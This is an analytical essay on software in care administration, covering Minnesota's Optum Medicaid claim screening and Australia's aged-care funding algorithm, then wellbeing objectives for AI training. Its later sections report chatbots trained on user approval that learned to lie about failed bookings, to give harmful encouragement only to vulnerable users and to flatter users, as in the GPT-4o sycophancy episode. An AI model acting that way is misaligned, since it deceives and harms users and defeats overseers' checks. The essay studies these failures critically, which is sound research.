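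Optum described its 183 tests in its *Vulnerability Assessment* (January 2026). Of these, 116 compare claims with written policy and 67 check for excessive billing. If a provider bills more than 24 hours of timed services in a day, the software applies the label "Impossible Days". Other labels mark long journeys and missing authorisations. Optum says that AI helped to compile the list of tests, but the examples it gives are simple rules that an analyst could have written without AI. A dishonest provider who knows the rules can also avoid them easily, for example by billing 23 hours instead of 25.

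### What the first report counted

Before checking new claims, Optum ran its tests on old ones, covering the $9.4 billion the state paid for the 14 services from January 2022 to October 2025. That total doesn't measure how much was paid improperly.

Optum reported $52.3 million in payments that broke a clearly written rule, about 0.6% of the total. It identified another $1.7 billion in payments that the state might have refused or reduced if its policies had been clearer.

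| Service | Broke a written rule | Might have failed a clearer rule |
|---|---|---|
| Autism therapy | $8.6 million | $1,051.8 million |
| Individualised home support | $5.2 million | $429.6 million |
| Night supervision | $11.5 million | $196.2 million |
| Medical transport | $24.0 million | $17.4 million |
| Personal care | $706 | $0.8 million |
| The other nine services | $7.4 million | $53.3 million |
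| **Total** | **$56.7 million** | **$1,749.0 million** |

The first column adds up to $56.7 million. Optum's published total differs slightly because it mistakenly leaves out the first two services on its list, housing support and peer recovery.

The state can probably recover some of the first sum. Optum cautions that neither sum implies fraud and that reviewers may find some of the payments proper. Most of the claim lines in the first column were for medical transport, averaging $37 each, and errors that small could easily be billing mistakes.

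The $1.7 billion is much weaker evidence of wrongdoing because the existing rules did not clearly forbid those payments. Autism therapy accounts for 60% of it. John Connolly, then the department's deputy commissioner, said that more than 90% of the claims from autism centres did not clearly match policy. He added that the tests might be flagging good claims, or that centres might not know how to file claims properly. Flagging so many claims does little to help investigators find the dishonest centres, but it suggests that the policy needs rewriting.

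Personal care appears to have very few faulty claims, with six faulty lines in nearly four years. (Optum describes it as the largest area of potential savings, but its own tables contradict this.) But a claim can be filled in correctly for a visit that never happened. The auditors in Kansas caught most of their faulty claims by comparing them with care plans.

This is why the report could not settle how much fraud there was. Joe Thompson, a former federal prosecutor, said in December 2025 that he suspected at least $9 billion of fraud in the 14 services since 2018. At that time, criminal charges for Medicaid fraud totaled about $26 million. Claims data alone cannot show which figure is closer to the actual amount.

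Optum also credited the heightened scrutiny with a fall of more than $165 million in spending between the third and fourth quarters of 2025, more than 25% of what the state had spent on these services in an average quarter. Some of the fall probably came from stopping fraud. But the state had also closed the housing programme, and it held back payments at the end of December. Paying those bills in January would lower the fourth quarter's spending without saving any money.

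### The payments that stopped

Agencies had understood that the state would delay only suspicious claims, but on 30 December it suspended all payments for the 14 services, a few days before agencies expected their money. Minnesota Reformer's *DHS abruptly delayed all payments to providers of 14 Medicaid services* (2026) describes what followed. AM Home Health Care, an agency in St Paul with 45 clients, covered one payroll from its reserves, then told its staff it could not promise the next. Some personal care assistants stopped coming to work, and the owner tried to look after their clients himself. An agency in Brainerd was still missing more than $200,000 in mid-January. One provider took out a second mortgage to pay staff.

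If an agency bills $100,000 every two weeks, spends $80,000 of it on wages and has $3,000 left after all its costs, it would need to save that surplus for about a year to cover one missed payroll. The state was within its legal limit of 30 days, but agencies used to being paid every two weeks had no reason to hold that much cash.

Payments resumed in January, but perhaps 40% of December's claims missed an early deadline that nobody had explained to providers. By then the state was processing about 100,000 claims every two weeks. It refused more than 70 in the first cycle and flagged none for fraud. If that cycle was a normal size, the state delayed about 1,400 claims for every one it refused.

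Prepayment review did not require the delay. Optum noted that the state's payment system had no way to set aside a claim for investigation and building one could take months. That may be why the state held everything, though officials blamed a "compressed timeline". Jim Abeler, a Republican state senator who supports screening claims for extreme outliers, said he had advised the department to wait until it had brought in legitimate providers to help with the design.

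### Minnesota in late 2026

Prepayment review is now a permanent part of how Minnesota pays for these services. In February the state expected to establish the process by the end of the year, according to Becker's, in *Optum flags $1.7B in potential savings for Minnesota Medicaid program* (2026). By mid-October it had referred 379 providers of high-risk services for possible prosecution in 2026, according to the State of Minnesota's *Corrective Action Plan (CAP) Timeline* (2026). The timeline does not show how many of those cases began with an Optum flag, so it is hard to judge the software by them. The legislature also voted to extend electronic visit verification to most of the high-risk services.

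The state separately checked the paperwork and premises of nearly 5,600 providers, without using Optum's software, and in June it sent 3,411 of them notices removing them from Medicaid. By the end of October, about half of those had met the requirements and rejoined the programme. The state referred only 59 of the 3,411 to its inspector general. These results show that a first refusal can be a poor indicator of fraud.

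CMS also uses such methods on Minnesota. It says its own analytics, including machine learning, identified 870 Minnesota providers as high risk. The state says that CMS refuses to share the criteria, and that "Undisclosed methods and technology are not evidence we can act on." In November CMS refused to reimburse more than $112 million, which it extrapolated from 78 faulty claims worth about $112,000. The state says most of the faults were in paperwork such as signatures and dates. Extrapolating from a sample is a normal audit method, but the result depends on how the auditors chose the sample. Minnesota says CMS has not explained how it chose the 330 claims it reviewed.

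An agency in Minnesota could make much the same complaint about the state, which blacked out the weaknesses and many of the recommendations in Optum's report. The state argues that publishing them would give criminals a "roadmap", and the 24-hour rule shows this worry is reasonable. But honest agencies need to see the rules to correct their billing, and in an unredacted passage Optum recommends publishing policies so that providers can easily see how the state will judge their claims.

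### Eight funding levels from a set of answers

Australia uses software to decide a person's care budget, which is much larger than a single claim. Since 1 November 2025, older people who want government-funded help at home have been assessed with the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire. Its official handbook, the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT) User Guide* (2026), is more than 400 pages long. An assessor visits or phones to ask about the person's health, mobility and circumstances, which can take three hours if the person's needs are complex.

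Fixed rules then use the answers to assign the client one of eight funding levels. Aged Care Insite reports that these run from A$10,731 a year at level 1 to A$78,106 at level 8, and estimates that an error of one level changes a client's funding by A$5,300 to A$20,000 a year. A second algorithm decides how urgent the case is, which affects how long the client waits.

An assessor can also write notes, but the algorithm does not use them. For example, a hypothetical client has motor neurone disease, which weakens the muscles and often progresses fast. She can still wash herself, slowly, so the assessor records that she needs a little help, and notes that she will probably need a hoist by winter. The note helps the assessor write the client's support plan but does not affect her funding or her place in the queue. The government added a priority route for people with the disease in June 2026,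 after the tool had repeatedly underrated how urgent such cases were.

Officials distinguish this kind of algorithm from AI. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks ‘AI’ v ‘algorithm’ rather than answer the question* treated that distinction as beside the point. Officials are right that a fixed set of rules differs from a system that learns from data, since the same answers will always produce the same level. Fixed rules also make the tool easier to check than most AI. Anyone with the rules could work out a client's level by hand, which makes it harder to justify keeping them from the public for the tool's first eleven months.

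### Why assessors lost the last word

Under the previous system, the official guidance on funding levels, the Australian Department of Health and Aged Care's *Guidance Framework for Home Care Package Level User Guide* (2024), said that it did "not replace clinical judgement". Assessors could also override the new tool while the department was testing it. The government removed that power before the launch, and the law now forbids overrides.

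At a Senate hearing in April 2026, the independent senator David Pocock asked what the assessors were for. Julia Atkinson, a senior official, replied that the official who signs off an assessment checks that the answers describe the person accurately, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*. "The decision taken by the assessor is to run the algorithm," she said. Assessors told Aged Care Insite that the tool "handcuffs" their professional judgement (*Integrated Assessment Tool*).

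The government has a serious argument for the change. Greg Pugh, another official, told the senators that people with similar needs used to get very different help depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors put about 20% to 25% of home care clients on the highest of the four old levels, but as many as 60% in some jurisdictions. Some places have frailer clients, but a gap that wide probably also reflects differences between assessors. Pugh also cited the $4 billion that clients had not spent as a sign that some had received more than they needed. That evidence is more doubtful, because clients may also leave money unspent when they cannot find a worker.

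### Reviews and inquiries

By early June 2026 the department had received 989 requests to review the tool's decisions, against 170 in the whole of the previous financial year, according to Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. Per month, that is about ten times as many. It had finished with 606 of them:

| Result | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision changed or set aside | 132 |
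| Decision upheld | 92 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| No legal standing | 102 |
| Not specified | 65 |

Reviewers changed the decision in 59% of the cases where they either upheld or changed it. People with a strong case are more likely to request a review, so the error rate among all clients must be much lower. However, fewer than 1% of assessments led to a request, if assessments continued at the previous year's pace of more than 200,000. Sam Rae, the minister responsible, said in March that the tool was "doing a good job". The low rate of requests is weak support for that, because clients who do not know how the tool decided their level can hardly tell whether it made a mistake.

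Three official bodies have looked into the tool. The Senate began an inquiry into the whole home care programme in November 2025. The opposition senator Anne Ruston introduced a bill to let assessors change the tool's result. A petition, *End algorithm-only aged care assessments. Let a qualified human decide*, says that the Senate has passed the bill and the government is blocking it in the lower house.

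The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Inquiry into the Support at Home Program* (2026), a submission to the Senate, accepts that the government designed the tool for consistency but argues that it also serves to ration care and limit spending. The Inspector-General thinks frail people should not have to complain to get what the law promises them.

In October, the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the federal government, reported that the department had administered the system unreasonably and called the tool a "technological black box", according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026). The department had also failed to follow two recommendations from the public inquiry into Robodebt, an automated scheme that pursued welfare recipients for debts they did not owe. One called for plain explanations, a route to review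 and published rules, and the other for a body to audit automated decisions.

The department replied that it had trialled the questions 22,000 times in 2023 and adjusted the algorithm after more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25. The Ombudsman objected that the trials had used earlier versions of the tool, under earlier law. The charity MND Australia, in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026), had asked for an examination of the algorithm itself. But the Ombudsman did not test whether the algorithm's results were clinically right, and nobody has yet published an estimate of how often they are wrong.

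In mid-2026 the government added an escalation route for complex cases where the funding level does not seem to match the person's needs. Assessors can change the answers entered into the tool, but the algorithm still sets the level. The Ombudsman has recommended a broader power to replace results that are clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests, but the department has only "noted" the recommendation. The department published information about the funding rules on 6 October, though the Ombudsman was not sure that outside experts could use it to reproduce a result. A review route for exceptional circumstances should open in January 2027, and an independent review of both algorithms is due in the first half of that year.

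### When an override would help

Assessors disagree with one another, which is a reason to use an algorithm, but the algorithm can make the same mistake about everyone of a certain kind, which is a reason to let assessors override it. Suppose that 1,000 people apply and 100 of them have an illness that is getting worse quickly. The algorithm places those 100 one level too low and everyone else correctly. Assessors working without it make more mistakes, placing some people too low and others too high. If they could override the algorithm, they would raise the level for 150 people, 80 of whom need it.

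| Who sets the level | Too low | Too high | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessors alone | 150 | 150 | 300 |
| Algorithm alone | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Algorithm with overrides | 20 | 70 | 90 |

In this example the algorithm makes a third as many mistakes as the assessors, but the sickest clients bear all of them. The override barely changes the total and greatly changes who is affected. It reduces the number of mistakes only if more than half of the overrides are right. If leaving a person short does more harm than giving her too much, it is worth having at a lower rate:

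share of overrides that must be right = harm of too much ÷ (harm of too much + harm of too little).

If giving people too little care is three times as harmful as giving them too much, a quarter is enough. The government also has to count the people who wait longer because others received too much, which raises the required share. Officials told the senators they did not know how often assessors had challenged the algorithm's result, so they lack the first number needed for this calculation.

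If assessors cannot override the software's result, they may adjust their answers to change it. An assessor who is sure that a client needs more help can record "needs help" where "needs some help" would be more accurate, and this becomes easier as the rules become public. Unlike the American nursing facilities that recorded more diagnoses, assessors gain nothing from a higher level, but sympathy can also make a record less accurate. An override with a written reason would at least leave the disagreement visible.

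### Who pays for a mistake

When Minnesota's software wrongly flags a claim, the agency is paid late. The harm is usually temporary, provided the agency stays in business and its staff keep coming to work. When the Australian algorithm sets a client's level too low, the client loses thousands of dollars of care a year until somebody corrects it. The petitioner, whose partner has a brain tumour, writes that a new, lower level will take away the physiotherapy that keeps the partner walking.

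The public bears the cost of overpayments. Minnesota pays for visits that never happened, and Australia spends money on one client that could go to another who is waiting. These losses are spread across many people and rarely lead to complaints, so governments that relied only on complaints to find mistakes would tend to pay too much. Both governments therefore have reason to want a check that doesn't depend on complaints.

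In Minnesota, officials decide after the software has flagged a claim, and they can ask the agency for evidence the software didn't have, such as care notes. They can look closely at only a few of the 100,000 claims made each fortnight, so the software's tests largely determine which claims anyone reads. In Australia, an assessor meets every client, sometimes for hours, before the software decides. She has more evidence than any claims reviewer, but the law prevents her from acting on it.

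Appeals also differ. Australian clients can ask for a review themselves, with or without their assessor's support. In Minnesota, the agency sends the documents and argues about the claim. The people whose care workers stayed away in January had no decision to appeal, because the state had suspended payments to their agencies without deciding anything about their care.

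## What this implies for AI systems that aim at measured wellbeing

Governments use software to measure care, and some researchers now want to train AI systems on measures of wellbeing, which care is supposed to improve. These measures are numbers meant to show how well a person's life or day is going. Training on them would affect an AI roughly as pay affects a care worker, by encouraging some behaviour and discouraging the rest.

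### Who proposes wellbeing as a goal

Companies train chatbots partly by having raters compare two replies, then making replies like the preferred one more likely. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accept that this works when people can judge a reply at once, as with a piece of code, but think it works badly for personal advice. Suppose a user keeps asking whether a man who has gone quiet still likes her. Telling her that he is probably busy will please her every time, and raters judging each reply separately will not penalise it, but after some weeks it may have kept her from facing the truth.

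They want providers to offer at least one optional mode trained for long-term wellbeing and keep the usual training for other work. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) goes further by proposing human flourishing, which includes health, agency, meaning and social trust, as a governing objective for AI systems, with a "Return on Flourishing" alongside the financial return.

The candidate measures fall into four groups:

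| Measure | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | A life satisfaction questionnaire some weeks later | Slow, and few people answer |
| Rating of a conversation | Whether a reply comforts the user without endorsing a doubtful belief | Nobody may have checked that it predicts how the user's life goes |
| Behaviour | Whether the user comes back | Dependence and usefulness look alike |
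| Benchmark score | Replies to a fixed set of test prompts | Covers the replies, not the users |

Behaviour is the easiest evidence of wellbeing to collect. OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it cared less about time spent than about whether people left having done what they came for. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. But a user may return every day because she finds it useful or because she no longer trusts herself to answer an email without it.

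Self-report is closer to the goal but arrives late. If a user reports in March that she regrets a decision, the developer has to work out which of the hundred replies she read in January led to it. Anderson and colleagues suggest an easier substitute, a model that predicts from part of a conversation how it will turn out. This gives a training signal at every reply, but the signal predicts a self-report, which is itself a proxy for how her life is going.

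### What a careful measure captures

Social care already has a good example of a wellbeing measure. The Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit (ASCOT) is a family of questionnaires and interviews about the quality of life of people who use care services. Rand, in *Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit (ASCOT)*, explains that it looks beyond health. Malley, Towers and colleagues, in *An assessment of the construct validity of the ASCOT measure*, list its eight attributes:

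- food and drink
- being clean and comfortable
- feeling safe
- having control over daily life
- a clean and comfortable home
- social participation
- occupation, meaning how the person spends the day
- dignity

The score weights each attribute by how much people say it matters. Malley and colleagues tested the attributes with older people who received publicly funded home care in England. Councils log visits to clients like these by the minute.

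A wellbeing measure captures much more than a visit log does, as the example of the 84-year-old woman with the thirty-minute visit shows. Last night's supper, still on the counter, is relevant to food and drink, and her sister no longer phoning is relevant to social participation. The app records the same tick whether the worker washes her silently or kindly, but her answer to the question about dignity may differ.

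Her answers still don't show what caused them. If her sister starts phoning again, the score rises although the care agency has done nothing. The scale has no attribute for trust in a particular worker, so a change of worker affects the score only if it affects one of the eight attributes. The total can also stay the same when she is lonelier, if her home is cleaner.

It also matters who answers the questions. PSSRU (2024), the research unit behind the scale, offers an easy-read version for older people with mild-to-moderate dementia. For people who cannot answer at all, PSSRU's *Adult Social Care Outcomes Toolkit (ASCOT)* (2021) provides a version that someone who knows them fills in. NIHR School for Social Care Research's *Overview of outcome measurement for adults using social care services and support* calls for more work before researchers can safely compare the two kinds of answer.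 An AI companion for people with severe dementia would therefore learn from what a daughter or care worker believes about them, and it could raise its score by impressing whoever fills in the form.

The University of Kent's *ASCOT SCT4 Guidance v2.1* (2026) describes the questionnaire as a tool for research and evaluation. When it is used that way, usually nobody's income depends on a particular client's answers. Training an AI on the score would remove that protection.

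### An objective that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out what happens when a system pursues only some of the things people value. Their example is a program that recommends articles or videos. Its designer cares about advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), diversity of content (C) and the community's wellbeing (D). The true value is

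U = A + B + C + D, with A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100.

The limit stands for users' finite attention. Wellbeing is the hardest of the four to measure, so the designer puts only A and B into the objective. Suppose that the system starts with 1 each for A and B and 7 each for C and D, and raises A and B together:

| A and B, each | C and D, each | Objective (A + B) | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
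| 3 | 6.4 | 6 | 18.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the objective and the true value rise together, because the system began with too little of A and B. After the midpoint, the objective keeps rising but the true value falls, dropping nearly two points while the objective gains its last tenth of a point. A designer who watched only the objective would miss this decline.

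Their general result is that if the optimisation settles anywhere, everything the objective omits ends up at its lowest possible value. The total loss has no limit if more of any one thing eventually uses more resources than it is worth and some omitted thing can fall far enough. In home care, talk can't fall below zero minutes, but trust can turn into fear. The result also depends on everything drawing on the same limited resource. Sally and Joan's chat while Joan dressed used little of it, so measuring only dressing need not have harmed the chat.

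Adding a wellbeing score to an AI system's objective helps only as far as the score covers what people care about. An AI trained on ASCOT would pursue the eight attributes it measures, but people also care about things outside those eight.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give conditions under which the system does good. The designer can require it to leave everything outside the objective unchanged, though they admit such a system is hard to build. Or the designer can keep revising the objective to cover whatever people currently lack most. This works if the system wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for the designer to keep up.

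More recently, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, studied systems pursuing a fixed objective that judges only outcomes. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable system pursuing almost any such objective does worse than a useless but harmless one, unless the designer supplies an impractical amount of information about what people want. Limiting the system's capability by the right amount avoids the disaster and still gives valuable results. The theorem assumes a system that knows its environment and finds the best possible plan, so it describes a limiting case rather than today's chatbots. It also doesn't cover objectives that judge actions directly, such as imitating what good care workers do.

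### The overoptimisation curve

Overoptimisation means pushing a proxy so far that the thing it stands for stops improving or gets worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Developers often train chatbots against a reward model, a program that learns from people's choices to predict which reply they would prefer. Gao and colleagues needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and they trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on most of those labels.

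The simplest way to optimise is to write n replies and keep the one that the proxy scores highest. The distance d between the chosen replies and the system's ordinary ones grows with n:

d² = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The gold score then follows

R = d(α − βd),

where α is the initial gain from following the proxy and β shows how fast its errors catch up. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25:

| Replies to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Gold score (R) |
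|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| about 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| about 150 | 2 | 1.00 |
| about 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |
| about 24 million | 4 | 0 |

The reply that the proxy scores highest out of six is probably good, but the highest-scoring of 22,000 is more likely to be one that the proxy badly overrates, perhaps because it is very long or very flattering. The proxy's score rises all the way down the table. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from results with up to 1,000 replies, and it then predicted results with up to 60,000.

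Reinforcement learning, which changes the system itself instead of picking among its replies, gave a similar rise and fall:

R = d(α − β log d).

Developers can replace the proxy with a new one trained on fresh judgements. If they split the same training into k rounds, with a new proxy each time, the formula predicts a gain of βd log k. Going from two rounds to four therefore adds as much as going from one to two. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) likewise describes diminishing gains from successive rounds of retraining.

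The proxy in the experiment differed from the gold model, but the gold model was itself only a stand-in for human judgement. Human judgement of a reply can also differ from the reply's effect on somebody's life. The experiment leaves out this gap, which is very important here.

### What has changed since 2022

Later work shows that optimising an imperfect proxy doesn't always produce a fall, and that the result depends on the proxy's errors. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every reply by the same amount. It still ranks the replies correctly, so choosing the highest score does no harm. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes the dangerous case, in which the proxy's errors are more extreme than the real differences in quality. The top scores are then mostly due to errors, and more optimisation makes things worse.

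Errors of that kind seem likely in measures of wellbeing. A few users infatuated with a chatbot may give it higher ratings than any ordinary improvement in somebody's life would produce.

The amount of data also sets a ceiling. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain grows roughly with

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of human comparisons behind the proxy and K is d², the squared distance in Gao and colleagues' formula. Once K passes about log M, further optimisation adds nothing and may do harm. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with up to 300,000 comparisons. Ignoring constants, 300,000 comparisons support a gain only about 25% larger than 3,000 do. Comparisons of two replies are cheap to collect by the hundred thousand. Follow-up interviews about people's lives are not, so a developer who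 trains on them should stop early.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical questions, using an AI judge that checked answers against a list of criteria. A stronger AI judge graded the same models on separate questions. For the largest model, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then averaged 28.2% late in training, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by more than 20 points from its peak. Randomly dropping about half the criteria at each step raised the late average to 30.1% on medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science, though both scores still ended below their peaks. The stronger judge is also a program, so its scores don't measure whether the advice was good either.

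### Training on human approval

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals from simulated users. The starting model already had safety training and almost always behaved well, but within a few rounds it was encouraging some users to take drugs. When a flight booking failed, it told the user that the booking had succeeded, because users marked it down for admitting the error.

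The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated therapy users vulnerable, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to recognise these users from their background and gave harmful encouragement only to them, while giving everyone else sound advice. An average would hide this harm, because if 980 users each gain one point of wellbeing and 20 each lose ten, the average still rises by 0.78 points. A survey of 100 random users would include two vulnerable users on average, and would have about a 13% chance of including none.

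Two safeguards worked poorly. Extra safety training improved the model's scores on safety tests but barely reduced the harm in therapy conversations. Removing harmful conversations from the training data with a second AI stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot then tried to talk users out of booking. Scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language often did not change, even for the most harmful models. When Williams and colleagues had the chatbot write out its reasoning first, the reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user's wellbeing.

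No real person took part, and the researchers concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic. The experiment does show that the incentive exists and that models quickly learn to act on it in training. How often real users reward such replies is still unknown.

A similar problem has occurred in a real product. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's GPT-4o model, then began to withdraw the update three days after completing its release. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but they were released together,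 so it is unclear from this episode how much the ratings contributed.

OpenAI's tests of the GPT‑4o update before release had looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback and promised to give more to long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better proxy for wellbeing, but somebody who depends on a flattering companion may be satisfied for a long time.

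Studies of real users support the concern about reliance. Anderson and colleagues cite a 2026 study in *Science* by Cheng and colleagues, which found that flattering AI made people more dependent on it and less inclined to act for the good of others. They also cite a 2025 study by Luettgau and colleagues, in which people readily followed a chatbot's personal advice but were no better off. A developer who measured success by how often people took the advice would have wrongly concluded that the chatbot helped them. Reports of users who became delusional over weeks of conversation are more alarming, but they are individual cases and cannot show how common the problem is.

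### The newest benchmarks

Developers can now test for some of this before release. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), an open platform that experts helped to design, covers several kinds of effect on people and reviews narrower tests. HumanAgencyBench tests whether an assistant leaves important decisions to the user, and INTIMA tests whether a chatbot encourages companionship or keeps its boundaries. HumaneBench also tests how a chatbot behaves when its instructions tell it to ignore users' interests, as instructions from a company that sells subscriptions might.

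Most such tests score individual replies. The benchmark in *Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions* (2025) has 100 prompts, most of them about risks such as over-attachment and social isolation. Each conversation lasts one round, but attachment usually takes longer to form. *InvisibleBench* (2025), a proposed test for AI in caregiving relationships, lists several earlier benchmarks with the same limit. For suicide risk, the evaluation in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) simulates whole conversations and compares its scores with clinicians' ratings. Its developers warn against using it to certify safety, which is wise because a company that needed the certificate would train its system to pass the test.

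### Where the comparison with care work holds

The clearest parallel is that both kinds of measurement can leave out things that help people. Australian nursing homes get no credit for a lifestyle officer's singing group, and a chatbot trained on ratings gets no credit for encouraging a user to go back to her friends. Both can still do these things, but their objectives give them a reason to do less of them.

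Fixes also fail in similar ways. When Medicare stopped paying by the therapy minute, facilities recorded more diagnoses. When Williams and colleagues filtered out lies, the chatbot used discouragement instead, which was harder to detect. In both cases, the fix blocked the easiest way to raise the score but left the incentive to find another.

The parallel between the overseers of care work and those of AI systems is less exact. Most Swedish managers who gave an opinion believed that time tracking had improved home care, while estimates from official data showed no improvement. At OpenAI, the numbers were favourable but the experienced people had doubts. A disagreement between numbers and judgement is a good reason to delay a decision, because neither is reliably the better guide.

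### Where it fails

Care workers have motives of their own. Anne stayed for hours with a client on a broken stairlift, although nobody would pay her, because her contract had not changed what she cared about. Training an AI system, however, changes the system that makes the choices. Safety training had given Williams and colleagues' model habits that looked like scruples, but a few rounds of feedback overrode them where they reduced approval. An AI system trained on a bad objective therefore can't be relied on to make up for it as Anne did.

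A chatbot can also change the person who does the reporting. A wellbeing score may rise because a lonely man has made friends, or because the chatbot has persuaded him that he doesn't need any. If a questionnaire asks whether he has as much company as he wants, he could give the same answer in either case. A care worker could influence a client's answers too, but she sees a handful of clients and gets little feedback on what works. A chatbot's training can draw on millions of conversations, and every copy of the model then behaves the same way.

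Training also changes an AI system's behaviour more than wages change a care worker's. For ten pence a minute, a worker may move a few minutes of a visit from talk to washing, but she stops when the loss to the client bothers her enough. An optimiser that compares thousands of replies continues until its developer stops it.

Some differences between AI systems and care workers favour the AI. Workers face the multitask problem because their time and energy are limited. A chatbot doesn't tire, but the user's time is still limited, and she may spend an evening with it that she would otherwise have spent with her sister. Developers can also replay the same conversation with two versions of a model, whereas a council can't repeat a home visit under identical conditions. They can reverse a change faster too. OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore its earlier model, while Medicare paid by the therapy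 minute for two decades.

### Several measures, audits, weak incentives and appeal

Using several measures makes each one harder to exploit if they fail in different ways. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) suggests that a combination of proxies could be more robust, though it leaves the method for later work. A thumbs-up, a return visit and a high satisfaction score could all come from the same infatuated user, so combining them would help little. A follow-up question to a relative or friend would add more, but would reduce the user's privacy somewhat.

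Audits work best with evidence that the training never used. Yang and colleagues could see the decline only because a separate judge graded the models every 20 steps. Williams and colleagues think checks also need to cover conversations like those in training, which only the developer has. A random sample is poorly suited to finding a harm that falls on 2% of users, so an auditor would do better to oversample people who are isolated, very young or in distress.

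Weak incentives lead to less optimisation. For an AI, the nearest equivalent to the flat wage in the home visit example is stopping training early or keeping the new model close to the original. Gao and colleagues found that a penalty for moving away from the original model worked much like stopping early and gave no better quality at the same distance from that model. It is hard to know when to stop, because the proxy score can keep rising after quality starts to fall.

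Contract theory gives a reason to allow appeals. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares an AI's objective to a contract that cannot foresee every case. People who sign such contracts expect to renegotiate or to let a third party fill the gaps later. Anderson and colleagues would let users override the chatbot, change its goal or leave the wellbeing mode, partly to answer the objection that a company has no right to decide what is good for them. These options protect a user who feels lectured but do little for one who feels understood while getting worse, because she sees no reason to complain. Complaints alone would miss such cases, as with the Australian funding algorithm.

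### Can anyone check a goal that nobody measures?

Defenders of measurement can argue, with good reason, that a company that promises to care about its users' wellbeing but publishes no figures is asking for the same trust that English councils once gave to agencies' paper timesheets. Developers will optimise for something whether or not they measure wellbeing, and Anderson and colleagues point out that the current alternative is engagement and retention, which nobody audits for their effects on people's lives.

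That is a good argument for measuring wellbeing, but a weaker one for training on the result. A developer could train mainly on examples of good conduct and on ratings of particular replies, then use a scale like ASCOT, or one suited to chatbot users, only to check whether people are better off.

The separation between measuring wellbeing and training on it weakens as the score is used to choose models. A company that tests six versions of a model and releases the one with the best wellbeing score is weakly optimising for that score. By analogy with the invented curve, choosing the best of six is still on the rising side. If the company repeats this for every release over several years, and its engineers learn which changes raise the score, the pressure grows without anyone deciding to train on the score. An outside body could slow this by keeping the questions from the company, changing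 them regularly and reporting only whether a model passed.
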